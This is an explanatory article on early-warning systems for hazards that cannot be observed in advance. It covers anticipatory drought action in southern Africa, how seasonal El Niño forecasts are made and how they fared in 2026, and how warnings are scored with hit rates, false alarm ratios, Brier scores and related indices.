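# Early-warning systems for hazards that cannot be observed in advance: lead time, false alarms and response

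## What an early-warning system does

An early-warning system is a way to learn that harm is coming while there is still time to act. In southern Malawi, for example, farmers need seed before the rains that come around November, so an aid agency that wants to give out drought-tolerant seed must commit by about September, before there is any rain to measure. On 19 August 2025, the country's meteorological department confirmed drought alerts in three districts for the second month running. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food-aid agency, and the government then activated a plan they had already drawn up. WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Malawi* describes the plan: text messages with farming advice for some 1.36 million people from September, fast-maturing seed and fertiliser for about 21,000 people in September and October, and cash for the same households in January and February,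 when food is scarcest.

Relief workers call this *anticipatory action*, which means delivering help before a forecast disaster strikes, under a rule and with money agreed beforehand. In Madagascar, a forecast issued in September 2024 for the October to December rains passed the threshold for a moderate drought in one southern district, and a committee activated the local plan, WFP reported. Two years later, the UN's relief chief released $6 million for the same part of the country. *United Nations (UN) relief chief unlocks preventative funding*, a notice from the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), cited forecasts of well below average rain from November to February. The strongest El Niño on record was under way at the time, according to allAfrica's *UN Agencies Appeal for Help to Protect Weakest From Unprecedented El Niño* (2026). In both cases, people spent money while the season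 could still have turned out wet.

### Four parts that work in series

Definitions of an early-warning system vary, but aid agencies commonly start from the UN's. The entry *Early warning system*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting of the hazard, communication of the warning by an official source, and preparedness to respond. A *hazard* here is any event or condition that can cause harm.

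Malawi's system had all four elements. Knowledge of the risk meant knowing which districts dry out and which households would go hungry, though work on the national register of poor households was still under way when the alert came. The meteorological department made the forecasts, and communication was by text message from September to March. To build the capacity to respond, WFP had been arranging suppliers of seed, fertiliser and cash transfers since July, before anyone knew whether it would need them.

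UNDRR adds that failure in one component, or poor coordination between them, could make the whole system fail. The parts work one after another, so a flawless forecast does not help a farmer who cannot read the language of the warning, and a warehouse full of seed is of little use if nobody learns where to send it until planting is over. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four parts works nine times in ten, independently of the others. The whole system then works about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). If communication works only three times in ten, the whole system works 22% of the time. A perfect forecast would raise that to 24%, whereas doubling the reach of the messages would raise it to 44%. Real failures are not independent, since a ministry short of money tends to be weak in several places at once, but the next dollar is still better spent on the weakest part.

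The forecast may often not be the weak part of an early-warning system. Practical Action's *Aligning Anticipatory Action and Early Warning Systems Thinking for Climate Resilience* (2025), a working paper from a development charity, asserts that forecasters predicted the deadliest and costliest climate disasters of this century. The paper gives no tally to support this, so the claim is better read as practitioners' judgement than as a measurement. It also cites a 2023 UN survey in which fewer than half of the least-developed countries had a system covering several hazards.

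### From outlook to outcome

An *outlook* gives the probability of different future conditions, before anyone has decided what to do about them. *A Practical Guide to Seasonal Forecasts* (MacLeod, Klassen, Daron and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual form. Forecasters sort past seasons into three equal groups, dry, normal and wet, so each has a 33% chance when nothing else is known. This probability is the *base rate*. An outlook might raise the chance of a wet season to 45%, which still leaves a 55% chance that the season will not be wet. Malawi's programme looked for a slightly rarer event, a drought severe enough to occur at most one year in four, so its base rate was 25%.

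A *warning* goes further than an outlook because somebody has judged the probability high enough for particular people to act, and has told them so. Many programmes avoid improvising that judgement under pressure by using a *trigger*, a rule fixed in advance that links a forecast or measurement to a specific action. Chatham House, a London policy institute, gives the example of a city opening its cooling centres when the forecast is above 40°C. In Malawi the trigger was two consecutive monthly alerts at the one-in-four level. The practical reason for using triggers is that an organisation that wants funds released before a disaster has to define beforehand where and when it will spend them, according to the Anticipation Hub, an online exchange for people who run such programmes. Some organisations instead rely on expert judgement or combine it with fixed thresholds.

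Once the season is over, a warning is a *hit* if the event followed and a *false alarm* if it did not. An event that nobody warned of is a *miss*. The fourth outcome, no warning and no event, attracts no attention, though it is the usual one for rare hazards. All of these labels depend on what people have agreed to count as the event.

A drought warning in Mozambique shows how hard it can be to identify a false alarm. According to WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Mozambique*, forecasts of drought in Gaza province crossed the action triggers for four districts on 26 September 2025, and for a fifth in October. The forecasts came from an *ensemble*, many runs of one model from slightly different starting points, whose spread gives the probabilities. Cash, seed and repairs to water points followed. Four months later, floods had affected an estimated 652,000 people in the south and centre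 of the country, most of them in Gaza, according to OCHA's *Flash Update No.5* (2026). The drought warning may have been a false alarm, but the floods alone do not prove it. The heavy rain began only in mid-December, and MacLeod and colleagues point out that a place can receive a month's rain in a day, flood, and still end the season below its normal total. Scoring the warning would require rainfall data for the districts and months that the forecast covered.

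Malawi's result is no easier to interpret. WFP's *Malawi Country Brief* (2026) put national yields near average, with shortfalls in some areas after dry spells and late rains. WFP also credits the programme with raising the average maize harvest in two of the three districts from 328 kg per household the season before to 1,295 kg. That figure compares two different years, with no group of similar households that went without the seed. The good harvest could mean that the seed protected people from a drought or that the drought never came.

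### Lead time and action time

*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the arrival of the hazard. *Action time* is the time needed to decide, pass the message on and complete the protective action. A warning helps only if the lead time is longer than the action time:

lead time > time to decide + time to pass the message on + time to complete the action

WFP and its partners had 74 days, from 19 August to the start of November, to deliver seed to thousands of households. They had set aside September and October for the delivery, which left little slack. The work done since July made this feasible, because a contract negotiated before the trigger does not use up the lead time after it. If the rule had required a third monthly alert, confirmed in mid-September, they would have had only about six weeks.

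The same warning leaves more time for some actions than for others. Seed had to arrive before planting, but there were more than four months to arrange cash for January. Floods leave less time. The Financial Protection Forum's *Windows of Action* (2025), a note on disaster finance, puts the typical window before a flood at around ten days. It suggests leaving that window to humanitarian groups that can move fast, with larger, slower government schemes following afterwards. Even an accurate ten-day forecast comes too late for a programme that needs three weeks to pay out cash before the water arrives.

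For slow hazards, the condition is less clear-cut than the inequality suggests. When a harvest fails, families first cut meals and borrow, and Financial Protection Forum notes that they typically turn to the most damaging measures last, sometimes months after the drought. Help that comes too late to save the crop may still save the livestock. Whether help is too late depends on its purpose, which is why Practical Action wants forecasters and relief planners to set lead times and alert thresholds together.

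### Why some hazards stay out of sight

Forecasters in August cannot observe a drought that will happen in November. Other hazards cannot be observed in advance for different reasons, and the reason determines what evidence forecasters can use.

Next season's drought does not exist yet, but the conditions that tend to come before it can be measured. The most important is the temperature of the ocean surface, which changes slowly enough to influence the weather for months. Decades of records show how often a given state of the ocean preceded a dry season. Forecasters need both the current measurements and these records to estimate the probability of a drought. Where a region's rainfall has no link to such slow drivers, MacLeod and colleagues say, no amount of extra research or computing power will produce a useful forecast.

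Precursors can also appear on land. In Mongolia, a *dzud* is a summer drought followed by an extreme winter that kills large numbers of livestock. In the summer of 2017, more than 70% of the country was in severe drought, which left herders without reserves of hay. The Mongolian Red Cross used a risk map that combined forecasts of snow and temperature with estimates of how much hay the pastures could yield and how many animals would need it. The hay shortage could be measured before the winter began.

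Pressure inside a volcano already exists but is hard to reach, so volcanologists work from indirect signs such as small earthquakes, swelling ground and escaping gas. An untested ability in an AI model is hidden in a similar way. The finished model either can or cannot do the thing, given suitable prompting and tools, but nobody knows until somebody tries. Developers look for such abilities with *capability evaluations*, tests of what a model can do, and some set an alert threshold below the level they regard as dangerous. A test that draws out an ability shows that the model has it, but a test that fails to do so may show only that the testers went about it badly, much as a quiet seismometer does not prove that a volcano is safe.

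Misuse, such as fraud or sabotage, has no physical precursor that can be measured like the temperature of the Pacific, because it depends on a choice the person may not have made yet. Other evidence is still available, such as who has the means, what similar people did in the past, and traces of preparation, like a purchase or a string of suspicious requests. But past frequencies are a poor guide when people, unlike the weather, can respond to the warning system itself. An attacker who learns which requests raise an alarm can word them differently, so a sign that worked last year may be worthless this year. When an attack never comes, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have frightened the attacker off.

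Real hazards often combine these. An AI-assisted attack requires a model ability that may be hidden and a person who decides to use it, and evidence about either is little help in assessing the other.

### What a given forecast cannot deliver

Ideally, warnings would come early, always be right and miss no events. With a given forecasting system, improving one of these makes another worse. As MacLeod and colleagues explain, if you act whenever the probability reaches 60%, then on a 60% forecast there is a 40% chance that you will act in vain. If you require a higher probability, you will act in vain less often but miss more events.

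In an invented example, drought occurs in 25 of 100 seasons, and forecasts are issued in June and September. Both are calibrated, meaning that drought occurs as often as they predict. The September forecast gives a 60% chance of drought in 20 seasons (12 droughts), 30% in 30 seasons (9 droughts) and 8% in 50 seasons (4 droughts). The June forecast is based on less information, so its probabilities are closer to the base rate of 25%. It gives a 40% chance in 20 seasons (8 droughts), 30% in 30 seasons (9 droughts) and 16% in 50 seasons (8 droughts).

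| Forecast and rule | Warnings | Hits | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September, warn at 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 13 |
| September, warn at 30% or more | 50 | 21 | 29 | 4 |
| June, warn at 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 | 17 |
| June, warn at 30% or more | 50 | 17 | 33 | 8 |

With the September forecast, the looser rule avoids nine misses but adds 21 false alarms. Forecasting in June gives three more months of lead time, but the same number of warnings produces more misses and more false alarms. To catch 21 droughts from June, a programme would have to warn in about 75 seasons instead of 50. A forecast made early enough gives every season the same 25% chance of drought, so a programme can only warn every season or never.

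This trade-off holds only for a given forecast. A better model or better observations can reduce both misses and false alarms, and a programme that learns to act faster can wait for the September forecast without losing the benefit of the warning. Programmes can also soften the choice by acting in stages. Financial Protection Forum describes designs that release a small sum early for readiness and a larger one closer to the event. Mozambique's scheme works similarly, with preparations based on the August forecasts and payments made only after later forecasts had crossed a second trigger. Trainers quoted in Anticipation Hub's *The basics of forecasting for anticipatory action* also recommend a stop mechanism, a rule for cancelling some of the actions a day or two before the expected date if the forecast has changed. This is feasible for a truck that has not yet left the depot, but not for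 seed that a family has already planted.

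## Making the outlook: how seasonal climate forecasts work

Nobody can accurately forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead, because small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is no better than the average for the time of year. Forecasters can still issue outlooks for seasons up to six months away because these outlooks predict only averages over months and large regions.

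Those averages depend partly on the slowly changing temperature of the sea. A large patch of unusually warm ocean warms and moistens the air above it, which shifts winds and rain thousands of kilometres away. A passing storm can outweigh this effect on any one day, but over three months the effects of storms partly cancel out while the ocean's influence persists, changing the odds of a wet or dry season.

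### El Niño, La Niña and African rain

The tropical Pacific has the largest influence of this kind. In most years the trade winds blow from east to west along the equator and pile up warm water near Indonesia, while cold water rises off South America. During El Niño these winds weaken, warm water spreads back east and the rain clouds follow it. The shift in rainfall weakens the winds further, so the warming reinforces itself for some months. La Niña is the opposite state, with stronger winds and a colder eastern Pacific. Scientists call the cycle the El Niño-Southern Oscillation, or ENSO.

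Forecasters track El Niño and La Niña with the Niño 3.4 index, which measures how far the surface temperature in a box of the central Pacific is above or below its average for the time of year. Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), a weekly status report from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), sets the threshold for El Niño at 0.5°C above average and for La Niña at 0.5°C below. The atmosphere must also have responded, and forecasters must expect the temperature difference to last three months. Since February 2026, NOAA has used a relative version of the index, which subtracts the average warming across all the tropical oceans. The 2026-27 event looks about a degree smaller on this version.

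El Niño usually brings more rain to East Africa from October to December and less to much of southern Africa in the main rainy season that follows. La Niña tends to do the reverse. However, the strength of an El Niño is a poor guide to how much rain will fall. The events of 1997-98 and 2015-16 reached almost the same peak on the relative index, but the first brought severe floods to East Africa and the second only a moderately wet season. This was partly because the western Indian Ocean was exceptionally warm compared with the eastern side in 1997. This pattern, called a positive Indian Ocean Dipole, carries moist air towards the East African coast.

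### From measurements to three probabilities

An outlook starts with measurements from satellites, ships, moored buoys and floats that drift below the surface. The deeper readings matter because signs of El Niño often appear there first. When the trade winds weaken for a few weeks, they set off a Kelvin wave, a broad pulse that travels east along the equator and pushes the boundary between warm and cold water deeper. The Climate Prediction Center recorded the start of such waves in December 2025 and in January, March and June 2026. According to the center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), the surface of the central Pacific was only 0.4°C warmer than average in mid-May, not enough for El Niño, but the heat beneath it had increased for six months in a row.

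Forecasters feed the measurements into a dynamical model, which simulates the ocean and atmosphere with physical equations. They run it many times to produce an ensemble, and the runs soon differ in the weather they predict for any given day. But if the state of the ocean favours a dry season, more of the runs will be dry. Some centres also use statistical models, which use past relationships between the ocean and rainfall to predict the coming season.

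As a dynamical model runs, its climate drifts away from the real one, for example by becoming too wet, and the size of the error depends on how many months it has run. To correct for this, centres make hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates that use only what was known then. Calmanti and Dell’Aquila (2024), in *Evaluation of the hit-rate of seasonal forecasts for tercile categories*, used hindcasts for 1993 to 2016 from eight centres. They compared each run with the same model's other runs at the same lead time, instead of with the raw observations. Suppose that rain gauges in a region average 300 mm for a season, but a model's hindcasts average 380 mm, and a third of them fall below 350 mm. A new run that produces 340 mm is wetter than the gauge average, but forecasters should count it as dry because it falls in the driest third of that model's hindcasts.

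Forecasters next pool models from different centres, as the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, does every month. Pooling reduces errors that differ between models, but not those that all the models share. Forecasters then count how many runs fall in each third. If 50 of 100 corrected runs are in the driest third, 30 in the middle and 20 in the wettest, the raw outlook is 50% below normal, 30% normal and 20% above normal.

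People often adjust these numbers. A team of about ten decides NOAA's official El Niño odds after weighing several models and the latest observations, according to the Climate Prediction Center's *Official NOAA CPC ENSO Probabilities* (2026). In Africa, national meteorological services and the users of their forecasts meet before each main rainy season in a regional outlook forum and agree on one set of probabilities. According to *A Practical Guide to Seasonal Forecasts*, these forums tend to hedge towards "normal" even when the models strongly favour another outcome. The guide reproduces the March to May 2018 outlook from the forum for the Greater Horn of Africa, which gave part of the region a 40% chance of a wet season, 35% normal and 25% dry. That season was among the wettest on record in Kenya, which does not make the outlook wrong, but a 40% chance gave few people a reason to prepare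 for floods.

### What "50% below normal" means

Suppose a district receives the 50-30-20 outlook above for October to December, and only the ten driest of its last 30 such seasons had less than 220 mm of rain. The outlook then gives a 50% chance of a total below 220 mm, compared with 33% based on the record alone.

If forecasters issued this outlook 30 times and it was calibrated, about 15 of the seasons would be dry, 9 normal and 6 wet. A farmer who switched to drought-tolerant seed every time would do so unnecessarily in about 15 seasons, compared with about 20 if the 30 seasons were picked at random. The improvement is smaller than many people expect when they hear a forecast of drought.

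The "below normal" category also covers very different outcomes. Where people are used to 220 mm of rain, a total of 210 mm would barely trouble them, but 80 mm would ruin the harvest. The 50% chance of below-normal rainfall is therefore not enough to work out the probability of disaster. If a programme is meant to respond to the driest one in four or one in ten seasons, forecasters need to count the model runs that fall below that lower threshold.

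The 50% chance applies to average rainfall over the whole area, not to any particular village, and it does not mean that half the villages will be dry. Tropical storms are patchy enough to soak one village and miss the next. The outlook also does not predict when in the season the rain will fall. A district can receive 220 mm as steady rain, or as two downpours separated by a month of drought that kills the seedlings. People have to wait for short-range forecasts to learn about a particular week, and *A Practical Guide* recommends checking these weekly once the season looks risky.

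### Where the forecasts have skill

Calmanti and Dell'Aquila also measured how often the category predicted by the most model runs was the one that occurred. They call this the hit rate, though it differs from the share of events that were warned of. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The comparison covered eight regions, five variables and lead times of up to six months. The best scores, above 70%, were for temperature in regions around the Pacific that El Niño affects directly. Scores depended heavily on the region and the variable, but little on which centre made the forecast.

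Even the best figures are uncertain measures of skill. Calmanti and Dell'Aquila did not remove the long-term warming trend, so some of the temperature score may come from simply predicting that recent years will be warmer than earlier ones. The record is also short. With 24 years for each calendar month, a forecast with no skill would often score anywhere from 24% to 43%, and a score of 50% would suggest skill but not prove it.

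*A Practical Guide* says that East African rainfall is more predictable in the October to December season than in the others, but that the forums often publish an outlook for every rainy season without telling users about the difference. A programme that has learned to trust the October forecast could easily place the same trust in the March forecast, which is less reliable.

The accuracy of an outlook also depends on the time of year when forecasters issue it. Forecasts of El Niño made between June and December are better than those made between February and May, according to NOAA Coral Reef Watch's *El Niño-Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Conditions and Alerts* (2026). Forecasters call this the spring predictability barrier. El Niño and La Niña tend to develop between April and June, and in the northern spring the winds and the ocean surface are only loosely linked, so a small disturbance may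 grow or fade. A forecaster in March has to predict whether the feedback between wind and water will start. By August it has usually either started or failed to, and the forecaster only has to predict how long it will last. The barrier reduces the accuracy of statistical models more than that of dynamical ones, perhaps because dynamical models can simulate the start of the feedback.

Machine learning offers a third way to build a model. In 2025 researchers from the UK's Met Office and the Allen Institute for AI tested ACE2, a model of the atmosphere trained on decades of weather data. Its hindcasts of North Atlantic winters were nearly as skilful as those of conventional models and used a small fraction of the computing power, which makes very large ensembles practical. But the researchers held the ocean's temperature anomalies at their starting values throughout each forecast. The result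 therefore supports using such models to predict winds and rain from known ocean temperatures, but doesn't show that they can predict whether an El Niño will grow.

### The El Niño that stalled and the one that followed

In early 2014 bursts of westerly wind sent a large Kelvin wave across the Pacific, and the heat below the surface reminded many scientists of early 1997. By June US forecasters put the chance of El Niño at 70% for the northern summer and 80% for the autumn and winter. But the trade winds did not weaken for long enough, the rain stayed largely in the west, and the feedback never developed. Forecasters finally declared a weak El Niño in March 2015.

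At that point forecasters gave the El Niño only a 50-60% chance of lasting through the summer. Instead it grew into one of the strongest on record, stronger than the event that had been forecast with more confidence. Meteored's *Super El Niño* (2026) gives its monthly peak as 2.72°C, in November 2015.

Both probabilities may still have been right, since an event with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five. But the outcome shows that warm water below the surface is not enough for a strong El Niño unless the atmosphere responds. NOAA's forecasters also noted in May 2026 that the ocean and atmosphere were closely coupled through the summer in the strongest past events, and that nobody yet knew whether this would happen in 2026.

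### The forecasts for 2026-27

The earliest hints of the current event came while the Pacific was still cool. On 13 November 2025, Climate Impact Company, a private forecaster, raised the possibility of El Niño in the middle third of 2026 in its *November 2025 ENSO Outlook* (2025), but gave no probability. Official forecasters were looking at the nearer season, and WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2025)* (2025) gave a 55% chance of La Niña and about a 0% chance of El Niño for December to February.

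The official odds of El Niño in mid-2026 rose during the northern spring, when forecasts are weakest. On 12 February the Climate Prediction Center gave neutral conditions a 56% chance for June to August. *ENSO Forecast* (2026), from IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University, records that one month later the center put the chance of El Niño in that season at 62%. In April the center gave El Niño a 61% chance for May to July. By 14 May it had raised that to 82%, and it put the chance for the following winter at 96%.

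Forecasters took longer to become confident about how strong the event would be. In May no strength category had more than a 37% chance. On 11 June NOAA declared that El Niño had begun and gave a 63% chance of a very strong event, according to The Watchers' *El Niño develops, NOAA estimates 63% chance of a very strong event* (2026). By 13 August the chance was above 90%, according to NOAA's text, reposted by Coyote Gulch as *The August 13, 2026 El Niño/Southern Oscillation (#ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026). An aid agency could therefore be nearly certain of an El Niño by May, but had to wait until August to be similarly confident that it would be very strong.

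From September, the temperature forecasts were too high. WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for September-October-November 2026* (2026) described the spread among models as narrow, "reflecting high forecast confidence". The next two issues, *Global Seasonal Climate Update for October-November-December 2026* (2026) and *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026), repeated this assessment and raised the forecast further. The forecast issued on 3 December was lower, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Supersized El Niño to persist into 2027, prolonging extreme weather risk* (2026). The table compares these forecasts of the traditional Niño 3.4 index with the measurements in Meteored's *Super El Niño mais intenso dos registros* (2026), which the Brazilian weather site calculated from NOAA data.

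| Season | WMO forecast | Issued in 2026 | Measured by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| September-November | 3.6°C | 3 September | about 3.1°C |
| October-December | 3.7°C | early October | 3.25°C in October, about 3.3°C in November |
| November-January | 3.8°C | 21 October | about 3.3°C in November |
| December-February | 3.6°C | 3 December | not yet known |

The September to November forecast was about half a degree too high, even though forecasters issued it as the season began. That error is as large as the difference between average Pacific conditions and an El Niño. December would have to average about 4.6°C for the October to December forecast to be correct. Models can agree closely and all be wrong, so a narrow spread is weaker evidence of accuracy than WMO's wording implies.

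NOAA's forecasters also became less sure of a record. On 8 October the Climate Prediction Center put the chance of a "historic event", 2.5°C or more on the relative index, at 83% for October to December and 70% for November to January. On 12 November it lowered both figures to around 60%, according to Diario Huarpe's *El Niño sigue creciendo y la NOAA advierte que podría romper récords* (2026).

By early December the event was very strong on any measure, but whether it was the strongest on record depended on the index. NOAA's official traditional average for September to November was 2.73°C, based on a different temperature dataset from Meteored's estimate. That beat the previous record of 2.59°C from 2015-16, according to Meteored's *Super El Niño já é o mais intenso da história dos registros* (2026). The relative index had not yet passed its record of 2.40°C, from the winter of 1982-83.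 The Pacific had been losing heat below the surface since mid-October, a sign that the peak was near. WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) nonetheless gave El Niño a near-100% chance of lasting through March 2027 and an 80% chance for March to May.

### Near certainty about the ocean, much less about the rain

The October outlook that forecast 3.8°C was much less certain about Africa. It gave a raised chance of a wet season in the Greater Horn from November to January and a weaker signal for a dry one in parts of southern Africa, with low to moderate confidence in African rainfall overall (Financial Express, 2026). The Indian Ocean Dipole, one of the influences on East African rain, had reached 0.9°C in September but was forecast to fall to 0.1°C by January, so its influence would weaken during the season.

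Even when forecasters are certain of El Niño, they can remain unsure about local rainfall, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a district has a dry season in 50% of El Niño years and 25% of other years. When forecasters think El Niño has a 60% chance, the chance of a dry season is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%. If they become certain of El Niño, it rises to 50%, and better forecasts of the ocean cannot raise it further. To go higher, forecasters would need a better understanding of what else affects the district's rain, or a reason to think that this El Niño will have stronger effects than past ones.

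NOAA holds that a stronger El Niño makes the typical effects more likely but does not guarantee them. Past records offer little help in estimating how much more likely. Celeste Saulo, the head of WMO, said that with a 3.8°C anomaly forecasters would be "out of our records, out of our statistics of what we can expect", allAfrica reported.

The problem also affects the ocean forecast. Dynamical models can simulate a Pacific warmer than any on record because their equations do not depend on past El Niños. *'Simply staggering'* (Keating, 2026) reports an analysis of 656 runs from 14 models in which the peak reached around 4°C, more than a degree above the 2015-16 record. But forecasters use hindcasts to correct the models for drift, and the hindcasts for 1993 to 2016 include only two El Niños of comparable strength. If models overshoot in very strong events, two cases are too few to reveal it.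 The shortfall this autumn is consistent with such an error, although one event cannot confirm it.

Simple comparison with past events has even less data to draw on. On the relative index, the 2026 event was at 1.97°C for August to October, just behind 1997. From that point to their peaks, the three earlier very strong El Niños gained 0.21°C, 0.45°C and 0.76°C, according to The Watchers' *El Niño reaches 2.0°C on NOAA’s index* (2026). The same gains would put the 2026 peak between 2.18°C, well below the record, and 2.73°C, far above it.

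How much the event differs from past ones depends partly on what people want to forecast. For rainfall, the relative index is probably the better guide, because tropical rain tends to form where the sea is warm compared with the rest of the tropics. On that index, 2026 still resembles 1997-98 and 2015-16, so those events are useful comparisons, though there are only two of them. Heat is different because crops and people experience the full temperature, including the background warming that the relative index removes. Carbon Brief, the climate publication for which Keating writes, projects that 2027 will average about 1.74°C above pre-industrial levels, with a 96% chance of being the warmest year on record.

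## Scoring warnings against what happened

One dry season cannot show whether a 50% chance of drought was the right forecast, so forecasters have to score many forecasts together. A badly chosen score can make a system look much better than it is, which became clear in the United States in 1884. From March to May, Sergeant John Finley of the Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes, usually for eight hours at a time. He reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

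| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Tornadoes were so rare that correct forecasts of "no tornado" made up most of the score.

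Finley's forecasts were still useful. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts, but only 0.9% of the others. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, points out that his main fault was forecasting tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred. Finley thought his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been unreported tornadoes.

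### Two triggers over forty seasons

Suppose a drought programme has records for 40 past seasons, 8 of them droughts, and tests two triggers on hindcasts. The looser trigger starts action at a lower forecast probability than the stricter one. The table also includes a programme that never warns.

| | How to calculate it | Looser | Stricter | Never warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | | 6 | 4 | 0 |
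| Misses | | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| False alarms | | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct negatives | | 26 | 30 | 32 |
| Accuracy | (hits + correct negatives) / all seasons | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Hit rate | hits / (hits + misses) | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms / (hits + false alarms) | 50% | 33% | undefined |
| False alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct negatives) | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| Critical success index | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0 |
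| Peirce score | hit rate − false alarm rate | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |

The looser trigger catches six of the eight droughts, but its accuracy is no better than that of never warning. Half of its warnings are not followed by drought, so its false alarm ratio is 50%. This is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate, which is the share of drought-free seasons in which the programme would have acted needlessly (six of 32, or 19%). An aid agency that has just received a warning needs the ratio.

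The critical success index avoids Finley's problem by leaving out the correct negatives. Gilbert proposed it in 1884 but noted that it still counts lucky hits. Twelve warnings scattered at random over these 40 seasons would catch 2.4 droughts on average. Subtracting the expected number of lucky hits from both the numerator and the denominator, as Gilbert suggested, gives the looser trigger a score of 0.31 and the stricter one 0.32, which reverses their order.

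The philosopher C. S. Peirce published his score the same year. He imagined that an infallible forecaster made some of the forecasts and someone guessing at random made the rest. The score is the share the infallible forecaster would need to make to produce the same table. It is 56% for the looser trigger and 52% for Finley. Always warning scores zero, as never warning does, because it raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate to 100%.

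These scores rank the triggers differently because each gives misses and false alarms a different weight. None of the weights comes from the farmers or the budget.

### How much eight droughts can show

With only eight droughts, one more hit or miss changes the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 93% for a hit rate of 6 in 8, and from 22% to 78% for 4 in 8. The programme would need 80 droughts, or 400 years at this base rate, to narrow the looser trigger's interval to between about 64% and 83%.

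The record can still show that the looser trigger is better than guessing. Picking 12 of the 40 seasons at random would catch six or more droughts only about once in 200 attempts. But programmes rarely test just one rule, and the combinations of indicator, lead time and probability threshold they compare soon number 100. With 100 useless and unrelated rules, there is nearly a 40% chance that at least one would do as well as the looser trigger. The usual protection is to choose a rule using some of the seasons and score it on the others.

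Real programmes often have even fewer events. Guimarães Nobre, Towner and colleagues (2024) describe how Mozambique's triggers were built in *Ready, Set & Go! An anticipatory action system against droughts*. They define a severe drought as a rainfall deficit expected once in six or seven years, and their forecasts cover 1993 to 2022, so a typical district has about five severe droughts to learn from. To avoid exaggerating the skill of their bias correction, they left out each year in turn and tested the correction on that year. They conclude that the system could cover 76% of the country's districts on average across the rainy season. Pooling districts adds less evidence than it seems to, because one drought usually hits many neighbouring districts at once.

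### Scoring the probabilities

A table of hits and misses describes only one trigger. To judge the forecast behind it, you can lower the trigger's threshold step by step and plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate each time, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In the example, the curve starts at the bottom left, where the programme never warns, and ends at the top right, where the programme always warns. Between these points it passes through the stricter trigger (6% false alarm rate, 50% hit rate) and the looser one (19%, 75%).

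The area under this curve is 0.80. This means that if you pick one drought season and one non-drought season at random, there is an 80% chance that the forecast gave the drought season the higher probability, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give an area of 0.5. For Mozambique, Guimarães Nobre and colleagues use the area to decide, case by case, whether the bias-corrected forecasts are better than the raw ones.

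However, the area under the curve depends only on the order of the probabilities, so doubling every probability would leave the curve unchanged. The *Brier score* depends on their values. It averages, over all seasons, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a drought, 0 for none), so a perfect score is 0.

Suppose the forecaster gave a 60% chance of drought in the 6 seasons when the stricter trigger fired, 30% in the 6 when only the looser one did, and 10% in the other 28. Droughts followed in 4, 2 and 2 of them. The Brier score is 0.1145, whereas someone who forecast the base rate of 20% every season would score 0.16. The score divides into three parts:

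Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution
0.1145 = 0.1600 + 0.0014 − 0.0469

The uncertainty, 0.2 × 0.8, depends only on the base rate. The calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is small because drought followed 67% of the 60% forecasts, 33% of the 30% forecasts and 7% of the 10% forecasts. Resolution measures how far those frequencies were from the base rate, and so how well the forecaster separated risky seasons from safe ones.

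Suppose an alarmist has the same information but forecasts 90%, 70% and 40%. The ROC curve and the resolution stay the same, but the calibration error rises to 0.1039 and the Brier score to 0.2170, which is worse than the score from forecasting the base rate every year. The calibration error is easy to fix, because anyone with the record can translate the alarmist's 40% into 7%, but this kind of correction can't help a forecaster with poor resolution.

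### Very rare events

Many of these scores fall towards zero as events become rarer. Ferro and Stephenson show this in *Extremal Dependence Indices* with six years of rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, both the hit rate and the false alarm rate fell towards zero. It is therefore hard to tell whether a low score means that the forecasting system is bad or that its task is difficult.

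Their solution, the *extremal dependence index*, measures how quickly performance declines with rarity. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, it is:

EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H)

On the extremal dependence index, random warnings score 0 and the maximum is 1. The stricter drought trigger, with H = 0.5 and F = 0.0625, scores 0.60. A system for an event that occurs about once in 9,000 occasions also scores 0.60 if it catches 10% of the events with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, although its Peirce score is only 0.10, against 0.44 for the drought trigger. Catching 10% of such rare events takes considerable skill, because the same number of warnings issued at random would catch only one event in 9,000.

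Ferro and Stephenson recommend adjusting the forecasts before calculating the index, so that the number of warnings equals the number of events, but neither drought trigger meets this condition. A system with no misses scores a perfect 1 even if it has many false alarms. A system can also score a respectable 0.60 when 90% of events come without a warning.

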